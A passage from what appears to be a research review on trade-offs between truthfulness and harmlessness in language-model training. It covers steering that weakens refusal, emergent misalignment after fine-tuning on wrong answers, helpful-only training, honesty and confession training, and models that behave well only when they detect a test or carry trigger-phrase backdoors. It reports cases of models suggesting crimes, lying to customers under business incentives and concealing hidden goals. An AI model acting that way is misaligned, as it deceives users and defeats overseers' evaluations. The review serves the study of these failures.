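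They also tested free descriptions, where the gains came mostly from a rule that accompanies the contrast. The rule excludes any token whose probability is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the likeliest token's. This moves random sampling closer to greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token. These are the shares of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object:

| Decoding method | Captions with an absent object |
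|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% |
| Contrast with a noisy image, plus the rule | 57.2% |
| The rule alone | 53.4% |
| Random noise in place of the contrast, plus the rule | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

One other contrastive method scored 51.8% on LLaVA, which beat the rule alone but not greedy decoding. Random noise of the same size performed as well as this method. The study of internal activations covered only yes-or-no questions on LLaVA.

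The greedy-decoding explanation doesn't apply to the main text results. Liu, Han and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model in the proxy-tuning comparison. In the DExperts study, the controlled and uncontrolled models both sampled from a similarly shortened list of likely tokens, and their wording was almost equally varied.

The other explanation, that the method pushes answers in one direction whatever the question, may apply to proxy-tuning. A tendency to call things myths would raise TruthfulQA scores, much as a tendency to answer "yes" raised scores on some image tests. Researchers could check for this by adding questions about surprising claims that are true and counting how often the model wrongly rejects them. The cancellation seen in the image methods may also occur in DoLa, since Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers start to gain probability at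 the same layer.

Adjusting every response in the same way is less of a problem for harmlessness than for truthfulness. Civil wording suits almost any prompt, so a method can reduce toxicity without distinguishing between prompts. But pushing every response toward refusal harms the answers to legitimate requests. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron (2026)*, which uses safety-tuned experts of about a billion parameters to guide larger models, therefore measures wrongful refusals separately from safety.

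## What training one target does to the other

Anyone who trains a model for truthfulness or harmlessness should measure both, because the same parts of the network can affect both. Suppose one number in a model's activations tracks how accurate its answer will be and a second tracks how likely it is to refuse. A truth vector computed from examples might be (4, −3). Adding this vector to the activations would raise the first number and lower the second, making the model more accurate but less likely to refuse. A test that measured only accuracy would miss the drop in refusals.

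The −3 could reflect a real conflict, in which the model can't become more truthful without refusing less. It could also be a side effect of how the researcher computed the vector, which a more precise method can fix.

As defined, truthfulness and harmlessness don't have to conflict, since a model can refuse a request without saying anything false. But many truthfulness scores also require an informative answer, and a model that withholds a lethal dose to avoid harm doesn't meet that requirement.

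### Steering toward truth weakened refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, measured both targets while steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained a tiny LoRA module to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a single hallucination direction. They then steered the model along this direction at several strengths, with negative strengths pushing toward truth. AdvBench and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests, and all results are percentages:

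| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongREJECT attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

At the strongest setting, the model achieved only 14% of the possible improvement on TruthfulQA, and it went from refusing nearly every AdvBench request to complying with three-quarters of them. Refusals fell sharply between strengths −2 and −3, so a safety check at a mild strength would have revealed few problems.

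Two existing truthfulness methods, Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX, also raised both TruthfulQA scores and attack success on this model. The trade-off therefore doesn't depend on one way of computing the direction.

It is less clear whether the steered models became more truthful in general. One example of a "truthful response" answers a question about race and crime with rates of 3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,444.9 per 100,000 people. The repeated digits suggest the model made the figures up. With TruthX, the model also explained how to write an article claiming, without evidence, that a vaccine is deadly. In these examples, steering seems to have increased the models' willingness to answer more than their truthfulness.

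Some replies from the model steered along the hallucination direction begin with garbled phrases such as "I'm't excited", so steering may have disrupted the opening words, where a refusal would normally appear. The attack success rates may also be somewhat too high, because the paper's examples of successful attacks include an ordinary guide to lighting a campfire. The same model scores 34.8% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions elsewhere in the paper, so the steering test, where its starting accuracy was 14.4%, must have used a different measure.

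### Overlapping attention heads

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. To find the hallucination heads, they switched off one head at a time and compared the effects on a wrong answer and a right one:

$$C=\big[\log P(\text{wrong})-\log P_{\text{off}}(\text{wrong})\big]-\big[\log P(\text{right})-\log P_{\text{off}}(\text{right})\big]$$

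Suppose switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer from −1.0 to −1.6 and raises that of the right answer from −2.0 to −1.8. Then $C = 0.6-(-0.2) = 0.8$. The positive value means that the head pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The researchers found refusal heads similarly, using refusals and harmful replies instead of right and wrong answers.

The two sets of heads overlapped, and steering toward truth weakened both. Suppressing the top 20 overlapping heads substantially raised attack success. This is good evidence that these heads support refusal, but showing that suppressing them makes answers more accurate would require a TruthfulQA score from the same experiment.

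The test format may also have created some of the overlap. In both searches, the model chose between options labelled A and B, so a head that helps pick a letter could appear in both sets. The refusal search also used only the 157 StrongREJECT requests on which steering had already broken refusal, so it was more likely to find heads that steering affects.

### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

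The proposed remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Mahmoud and colleagues identified the features that mattered most for refusing about 200 harmful prompts and those that mattered most for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. They discarded any feature that appeared in both groups. The remaining refusal features define a subspace $S$, and every fine-tuning update $g$ loses the part that lies in it:

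$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_S(g)$$

They then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions, with and without this protection. In a second experiment, they added harmful instructions and replies amounting to 10% of the dataset. All results are percentages:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Commonsense | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | AdvBench attack success | StrongREJECT attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8 | 34.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
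| LoRA | 80.8 | 33.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| LoRA with protection | 82.7 | 36.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| LoRA, harmful data added | 80.6 | 34.0 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| LoRA with protection, harmful data added | 82.0 | 37.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The choice of features mattered. When the researchers protected 100 random features per layer instead, the model trained with harmful data complied with 40% of AdvBench requests. Results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar, although StrongREJECT attack success rose from 1.3% to 1.6% after protected training on the harmless data.

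The experiment doesn't test whether the remedy removes the original trade-off, because the researchers applied it to fine-tuning on commonsense questions and not to steering toward truth. Fine-tuning on harmless data did little damage even without the remedy, and in the second experiment the harmful examples caused most of the damage. The gain in average accuracy over "vanilla" fine-tuning is about 6 points, not about 19 as the paper claims, because the baseline's seven scores average 68.7%, not 56.2%. The researchers note that the method may be impractical at scale because it needs a trained autoencoder. Training theirs required a billion tokens of text.

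### Whether harmlessness training rewards dishonest refusals

Huang, Tang and colleagues argue in *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment* (2024) that harmlessness training can reduce honesty. A model that replies "I cannot" to a harmful question may be able to answer it, so rewarding that reply would reward lying.

One study computed an honesty direction from factual statements that models processed under instructions to be honest or dishonest. Refusals scored significantly lower along this direction than helpful replies, and the low scores were concentrated in the opening words, where the model declines. Mistral-7B, which had no RLHF, showed a smaller drop than the two Llama 2 chat models, though it differs from them in other ways.

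Next, they steered the models toward honesty, either with this fixed direction or with one computed separately for each question. These are the percentages of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and of correct multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Test | No steering | Fixed direction | Per-question direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Harmful answers | 5 | 22 | 11 |
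| | TruthfulQA | 32 | 27 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Harmful answers | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| | TruthfulQA | 35 | 36 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| | TruthfulQA | 50 | 45 | 54 |

The per-question direction raised both TruthfulQA accuracy and harmfulness on every model, as expected if the two targets really conflict. The fixed direction caused more harmful answers but lowered TruthfulQA accuracy on two of the three models, so the added harm there looks like a side effect rather than a tradeoff for truthfulness.

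The low honesty scores are weak evidence of lying. A refusal isn't a statement of fact like the ones used to compute the direction, and the detector also flagged words such as "a" and "bombs". A better test would compare "I can't help with that" with "I won't help with that". If both score low, the detector is picking up refusal, not dishonesty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "cannot" can mean the model isn't allowed to help, rather than that it's unable to.

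Their theory predicts that preference tuning leaves accuracy on factual tasks low, but in their experiments, ordinary DPO on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data raised Llama 2 7B's TruthfulQA accuracy from 24.0% to 29.9%. DPO lowered the likelihood of both true and false statements, but lowered it more for false ones. Adding a term that pushed activations toward honesty raised accuracy slightly more, to 30.9%. GPT-4 also preferred the resulting replies to those from ordinary DPO, by 54% to 42%, on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

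These gains don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that preference data made models less truthful. Most of that decline came from supervised fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues measured their starting score after that step.

Later work supports the claim that making a model more truthful can weaken refusal, but researchers disagree about the mechanism. Huang and colleagues found that the weights most important for harmlessness barely overlap with those most important for honesty, while Mahmoud and colleagues found shared attention heads. Both findings could be right, because a head contains many weights and separate weights can alter the same activations.

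### Side effects in SteeringSafety

SteeringSafety provides a broader test, because Siu and colleagues measured how each intervention affected behaviours it wasn't meant to change. Their measure is the root-mean-square change in score. If one test falls by 3 points and another rises by 4, the result is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}\approx3.5$ points, and the harmful share is $9/25$, or 36%. These are averages over three models and five methods:

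| Intervention | Behaviour affected | Change in points | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce hallucination | Refusal | 0.8 | 70% |
| Remove refusal | Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Remove refusal | TruthfulQA and faithful rewording | 6.6 | 30% |
| Remove refusal | Sycophancy and other social behaviours | 12.9 | 99% |
| Remove refusal | Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |

Removing refusal tended to improve the category that contains TruthfulQA. This was the only one of 18 combinations in which benefits outweighed harms. The improvement fits the idea that refusal suppresses some truthful answers. But removing refusal also increased sycophancy and hallucination, so it didn't make the models more truthful overall.

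Reducing hallucination changed refusal by less than one point, far less than the collapse in the Llama-3 steering study. The difference may come from a filter that rejected edits if they changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. In a version of the benchmark that replaced this filter with a rule for when to steer, steering Llama-3.1-8B to rely more faithfully on a given passage partly jailbroke it. The filter can prevent a trade-off, but it can also hide one because it rules out stronger interventions that might have improved truthfulness more.

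Side effects also depended on the method. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with PCA to reduce errors about world knowledge also reduced errors about passages in the prompt, while steering with CAA increased the passage errors. If the targets themselves conflicted, both methods should have had the same side effect.

### When hallucination and harmful compliance fall together

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of a trade-off. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then used a classifier to identify neurons that were active specifically during wrong answers. In each of six models, fewer than 0.1% of neurons were enough to detect many hallucinations.

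The researchers then multiplied these neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Raising the activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give in to mistaken objections and comply with harmful requests, and lowering it generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety.

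But all four tests reward the model for resisting the prompt, so a model that objected to everything would do well on them. The researchers say simple suppression isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

Fine-tuning can also move the two targets together. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination. In preventative steering, the researcher adds the unwanted trait's vector during training, so that the weights have less need to learn the trait, and removes it afterwards. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering, using HarmBench, another set of harmful requests:

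| Trait in the training data | Model | HarmBench attack success | Trait score with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%, so steering against hallucination reduced harmful compliance far more than it reduced hallucination. Much of that drop in compliance probably came from preventing damage, since training on the hallucination data seems to have substantially eroded refusal. The improvement was also uneven, and Qwen2.5-14B still complied with about 40% of unsafe requests on XSTest, another safety test.

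Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success didn't change, StrongREJECT scores fell from 67% to 61% (an improvement), and unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so capability tests would not have revealed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, and the study did not test whether a random vector would have a similar effect.

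### Conflict or collateral damage

If collateral damage explains the trade-off, steering toward goals unrelated to truth should also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering meant to make models follow instructions or use a particular format made affirmative or structured openings more likely and refusals less likely. A model can therefore become less safe without becoming more truthful.

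*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success in most models. Researchers can remove that overlap by subtracting the vector's component along the refusal direction.

In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), the correction brought attack success below the unsteered model's level in most settings. Removing more directions gave no meaningful safety benefit and weakened the intended effect. But *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the correction only partly solved the problem, possibly because refusal involves more than one direction. Applying the correction to the Llama-3 truth direction would directly test whether truthfulness and harmlessness conflict. If the gain in accuracy disappeared along with the harm, that would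 be evidence that they do.

The conflicting results on hallucination may also arise because one study isolated it more precisely than the other. Gao and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones and excluded neurons that were active on other words. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their module only on wrong answers, so its direction could include anything distinctive about those answers, such as their style.

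Another possible explanation is that truthfulness methods that make a model answer more often tend to weaken refusal, while those that make it answer less often tend to strengthen it. Inference-Time Intervention fits this pattern, since it raised attack success here and reduced refusals on TruthfulQA questions in the *IDEEA* study.

Proxy-tuning improved both truthfulness and harmlessness, as did subtracting anti-experts for both targets from one model. These results are evidence against a general conflict between the two. But the studies measured harmlessness by toxicity, and a model can answer any question in civil language. A conflict is most likely on requests where an accurate answer would itself be harmful, and general truthfulness tests include few of those.

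## How far the training generalizes

A developer can train on only a small sample of the questions that users will ask, so it matters how far the effects spread. They can spread to new prompts of the same kind, such as requests for biographies of people who weren't in the training data. They can also spread to a different form of the same target. For example, a model trained to admit factual mistakes might also admit to a hidden goal. The effects can also spread from one target to the other, as when a model trained on false answers starts giving harmful ones. Success at one kind of spread doesn't guarantee success at another. Factuality tuning with DPO, for example, worked well on prompts about new people but poorly on new kinds of question.

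### Wrong advice that makes a model malicious

The best-known case of training on one target affecting others is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other contexts. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

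*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested whether ordinary wrong answers have the same effect. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. It also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones included more technical detail.

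The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each dataset and gave it 44 test prompts, including one that asked what it would do if it ruled the world. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the wrong-answer datasets caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Because the correct and wrong datasets used the same questions, fine-tuning alone can't explain the misalignment.

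Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones, but the scoring may explain this. Models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

A model also became misaligned without any wrong answers to imitate. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate replies, and it became misaligned in many of the areas they tested. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues suggest the training draws on something already in the model, and they found a feature in GPT-4o's activations consistent with this. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

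Models with earlier harmlessness training were about as misaligned as models without it after fine-tuning on wrong answers, but the harmlessness-trained models were less misaligned after reinforcement learning.

### Whether falsehood or implied harm does the work

Wrong medical advice is both false and dangerous, so training on it can't show which property causes the misalignment. To remove the danger, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had a model write wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They used a judge model's scores to sort the answers into five levels of wrongness. In one example, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at the mildest level, in London at the middle one, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the worst.

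When Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on the mildest maths errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% for the worst errors. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the training answers were less believable to the original model. The model's general capabilities hardly changed, so broad damage to them is a poor explanation for the misalignment. But the least believable answers were also the most absurd, and their absurdity could have had a separate effect.

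A second experiment controlled for this better. The researchers chose 12 recent facts that the model already believed and created two datasets asserting the same false version of each. For the first, they told a model to assert the falsehood. For the second, they described to a model a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. Neither set of instructions appeared in the training data. Training on the second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on the first, those whose activations still favoured the true version were the most misaligned.

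This matters for distinguishing factual accuracy from honesty. Both datasets teach the same inaccurate claim, but a model that still disbelieves the claim is also learning to lie. The evidence that belief is the cause is incomplete, because the two datasets also differ in wording. The evidence against implied harm as the cause is stronger, because two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, compared with 76–99% of each dataset of dangerous medical or financial advice.

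Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, found that training on false answers generalized much less. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of 400 blog authors from their writing, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy on its correct responses and another on the same responses with the final answer reversed. On questions about topics censored in China, pro-government framing fell by the same amount in both copies. Training on 34 persuasive but false responses had a slightly stronger effect, but it didn't change how often the model lied on MASK.

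The two studies are less contradictory than they look. A model is far more certain of the Eiffel Tower's location than of a stranger's gender. For those 34 responses, a probe correctly identified the author's gender 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Africa and Pfau also tested mainly for dishonesty, sycophancy and bias, while *Knowingly Wrong* looked for broader misalignment.

Training data can cause misalignment without being false or dangerous. One such dataset, from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same content caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when written as code than when written as conversation. Inside one Qwen model, the change caused by bad medical advice looked more like the change caused by unpopular tastes than like the change caused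 by the same advice in code.

They also found that misalignment was strongest on test prompts whose representations in the original model were close to those of the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Emergent misalignment may therefore appear broader than it is when models trained on advice are tested with questions that also invite advice.

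In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's subject from its task by writing harmful replies for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical text. They saw the same pattern in an artificial language where the "misaligned" answers were arbitrary sequences, neither false nor harmful. At least some of the spread of misbehaviour therefore seems to be ordinary generalization from one task to similar ones.

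The amount of harm in an example also predicts its effect poorly. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each example in three of OpenAI's wrong-advice datasets contributed to misalignment. Training OLMo 3 7B on the career advice made about 45% of its answers misaligned, and these are the rates after removing a fifth of the examples:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
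|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest estimated influence | about 40% |
| Lowest estimated influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to a classifier | about 47% |

The classifier labeled every example harmful and wasn't designed to rank them, so a better measure of harm might predict more of the variation. Some of the variation reflects how well the model learned the bad advice.

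These studies suggest that training data doesn't have to imply harm for the training to generalize. False answers can be enough when the model strongly disbelieves them, but the form of the data matters too. None of the studies ran a decisive test, which would compare every combination of true or false and harmless or harmful answers, using the same questions and format throughout.

### What spreads when refusal is removed

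Training a model to comply with harmful requests comes closer to the missing case of true but harmful answers, because a working recipe for a poison is accurate. Some researchers need models that never refuse, for example to measure whether an AI could help someone build a weapon. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study, describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance, along with maths problems to preserve their abilities.

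The change spread easily to new prompts of the same kind. The training was entirely in English, but the Qwen models also complied with harmful requests in Chinese. They became less likely to refuse questions on topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, even though the training data didn't cover those topics.

The models also became somewhat misaligned in general, and more so as training went on. Haiku often expressed a wish for greater capabilities but only occasionally gave highly inappropriate answers unprompted. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of benign data, harmful compliance stayed low and they saw no egregious misalignment. The content of the examples was therefore probably the cause. This may not be true of every model, since ordinary question-and-answer data weakened refusal in the two small models that Fraser and colleagues tested.

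Removing refusal also affected truthfulness. The trained models became more sycophantic, and several existing helpful-only models supported users who expressed delusions. SteeringSafety found a similar side effect in different models when it removed refusal by steering rather than training.

In other respects, the change was shallow. The models often expressed regret when the user asked afterwards about a harmful answer. They also kept complying when a system prompt told them to refuse harmful requests. Adding training on a written description of a helpful-only character reduced both problems and the misalignment, but much of the sycophancy remained. Removing refusal therefore does not inevitably cause broad misalignment.

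Training a model to stop refusing requests on one topic can also reduce its refusals on others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing in either cybersecurity or a category called safety. Refusals also fell in unrelated areas such as bias, more so after the safety training. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas largely restored refusals there. The study measured only refusals, so it doesn't establish that the models became malicious or less truthful.

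### How widely safety training protects a model

Some models refuse harmful requests without being trained to. In the helpful-only study, several base models (models trained only to predict text) learned to follow instructions by training on harmless maths examples, and some then often refused harmful requests. They presumably learned to refuse from their original training text.

Deliberate safety training can also appear to spread widely. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Askin and colleagues could undo most misalignment with good examples from almost any combination of subject and task, even though the misalignment had spread unevenly.

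But both results could depend on the test prompts. *ContextLift* (2026) reports that 34–38% of answers were misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, and that mixing in general safety data cut this to 1.9–5.6%. Adding one sentence to the test prompts that recalled the subject of the harmful data raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. When half of the safety examples also included contexts from the harmful data, the rates with the extra sentence fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Repeating the ordinary safety examples did not help.

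*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same problem with other remedies, including later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies. Safety training can evidently work on new topics and still fail on prompts that resemble the original harmful data. Developers should therefore test a repaired model on such prompts as well as on general questions.

### Honesty training on unrelated topics

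Chinese models are a natural test of whether honesty training spreads to new topics. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about censored subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often made false claims but sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently had some of the knowledge.

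The researchers then fine-tuned the models on honest replies about unrelated subjects. Some replies were honest despite an instruction to deceive, and others confessed to an earlier deception. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of known facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed rose from 26% to 73%. None of these facts were in the training data, so the model must have learned them earlier.

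Part of the gain may have come from weakening the censorship rather than strengthening honesty. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, though less than the honesty data did. Africa and Pfau's gender experiment reduced pro-government framing on these questions, even when it trained the model on wrong answers. Removing refusal had a related effect in the helpful-only study. Honesty training and refusal removal may partly do the same thing to a censored model.

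In a November 2025 study, Anthropic tested honesty training on models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. The study covered 32 such models, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. General honesty fine-tuning raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%, according to the published summary, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. However, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) notes that models trained to lie do not always believe the opposite of what they say, so some of the gain could be in accuracy rather than honesty.

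*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reduces that problem by first checking that a customer-service model knows what the customer is owed, then giving the model a business reason to deny it. Honesty training lowered the rate of lying under this incentive, while training that rewarded deception did not measurably raise it. Bad training therefore doesn't always generalize more easily than good training, although these tests were close to the training data.

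### Confessing mistakes and hidden goals

Training a model in one kind of honesty can also make it more honest in another. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which uses 770 examples to train a model to admit factual errors. After this training, the model also admitted to hidden goals that researchers had given it in a system prompt.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) tested whether it matters whose errors the model confesses. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 to confess wrong answers it had actually given and another to confess wrong answers it never gave. The questions and format were the same, which makes this an unusually well-matched comparison:

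| Test | Own errors | Outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions of wrong answers minus false confessions, when told to conceal mistakes | 5 points | 48 points |
| Wrong answers to questions the original model got right | 11% | 48% |

Training the model to confess outside errors also made it much better at revealing a hidden goal while acting as a tutor. The tests penalised false confessions, so a habit of confessing to everything doesn't explain the improvement. But the model also became far less accurate. Chaurasia and colleagues attribute this to the training conversations, in which the model gives a wrong answer half the time before being asked about it. A single truthfulness score could hide that the model became more honest under questioning but less accurate beforehand.

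One possible explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to confess them in effect teaches it to deny its beliefs rather than to be honest. The researchers tested this by comparing errors the model made often with errors it made rarely, and found that the training spread to hidden goals nearly equally in both cases. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since even the rare errors were answers the model sometimes gave. All the results come from one model, mostly with a single training run for each version.

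In *Knowingly Wrong*, training a model on answers it disbelieved made it misaligned. Chaurasia and colleagues, however, found that training on similar answers followed by a confession made the model more open about hidden goals. The confession may explain the difference by changing what the model learns from the false answer. But Chaurasia and colleagues did not test for broad misalignment, so their training could have done harm beyond reducing accuracy.

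### Training many good traits at once

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), looked for a positive counterpart to emergent misalignment. They wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

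The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that its training had not targeted. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The subjects tested included honesty, harmful requests, medical advice and cheating on coding tasks.

Training on health conversations alone also improved the model's scores on 17 of 19 non-health tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. However, the gain on questions from the original emergent misalignment study was only 3.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

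Rewarding beneficial traits improved seven of ten representative tests, but none improved significantly when the researchers used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. This is good evidence that rewarding the traits, and not just training on the conversations, caused the gains. It doesn't show that truthfulness or harmlessness alone would have produced them, because the researchers trained both together.

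The size of the gains also doesn't show whether truthfulness and harmlessness respond differently to training, because honesty had far more room to improve. Scores on the MASK honesty benchmark were below 50%, while scores for refusing harmful agent tasks were already about 95% or higher. The two targets don't seem closely linked by default. Across earlier OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between different alignment tests was only 0.107.

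The researchers also fine-tuned the improved model on bad medical advice. Its score on the misalignment questions fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. The smaller drop may therefore have come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Matched and unmatched comparisons

The best-controlled experiments hold most things fixed, but they compare two versions of training rather than two targets:

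| Study | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Questions, model and method | Whether answers were correct |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | The false fact and the model | How the data presented the fact |
| Chaurasia and colleagues | Questions, format and model | Whose errors the model confessed |
| *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* | Model and amount of data | Harmful or benign examples |
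| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Conversations and model | What the reward measured |

None of these studies trains one copy of a model for truthfulness and another for harmlessness, then measures how far each kind of training generalizes, so the two can only be compared across different experiments. Honesty training in one experiment carried over to censored topics it never mentioned, while safety training in another failed after one added sentence. These results don't show that honesty training generalizes further, because the safety test was designed to bring back the bad behaviour and the censorship test wasn't. When Chaurasia and colleagues applied pressure by telling models to conceal their mistakes, the copy trained on its own errors did no better than the original model.

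The evidence fits one prediction of the surface-form hypothesis, that harmlessness training works less well when harm appears in an unfamiliar form. It gives less support to the idea that the effects of honesty training stay close to its original topics. Models trained to confess errors on exam questions also confessed hidden goals, but only when the errors came from outside the model, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why the source of the errors matters.

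## Telling a changed model from changed answers

Training can raise a model's score without changing the model as the developer wanted. A model might refuse harmful requests only when it recognises a test, or it might switch to lies that a detector misses. This can happen more easily with honesty than with harmlessness.

### What a model can fake

Whether a sentence is toxic doesn't depend on who wrote it or what the writer believes, so a model can't fake a single civil reply. A refusal also denies the user help whatever the reason behind it. A model can therefore fake harmlessness only by behaving well under some conditions and badly under others. Smith and colleagues discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, and a test without the phrase would miss the misbehavior. DPO leaves a model's toxic vectors in place, but that isn't faking,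 because a model that could write insults and never does is still civil.

When a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it is hard to rule out that it behaves well only in tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. In one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of cases.

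Honesty has the same problem, and a dishonest answer can also look exactly like an honest mistake. Suppose a model says that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Boston, but says Paris after honesty training. It may have stopped lying, learned a new fact, or learned to write "Paris" after that one question without using the fact anywhere else. No number of answers to that question would show which of these happened.

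### A lie detector inside preference training

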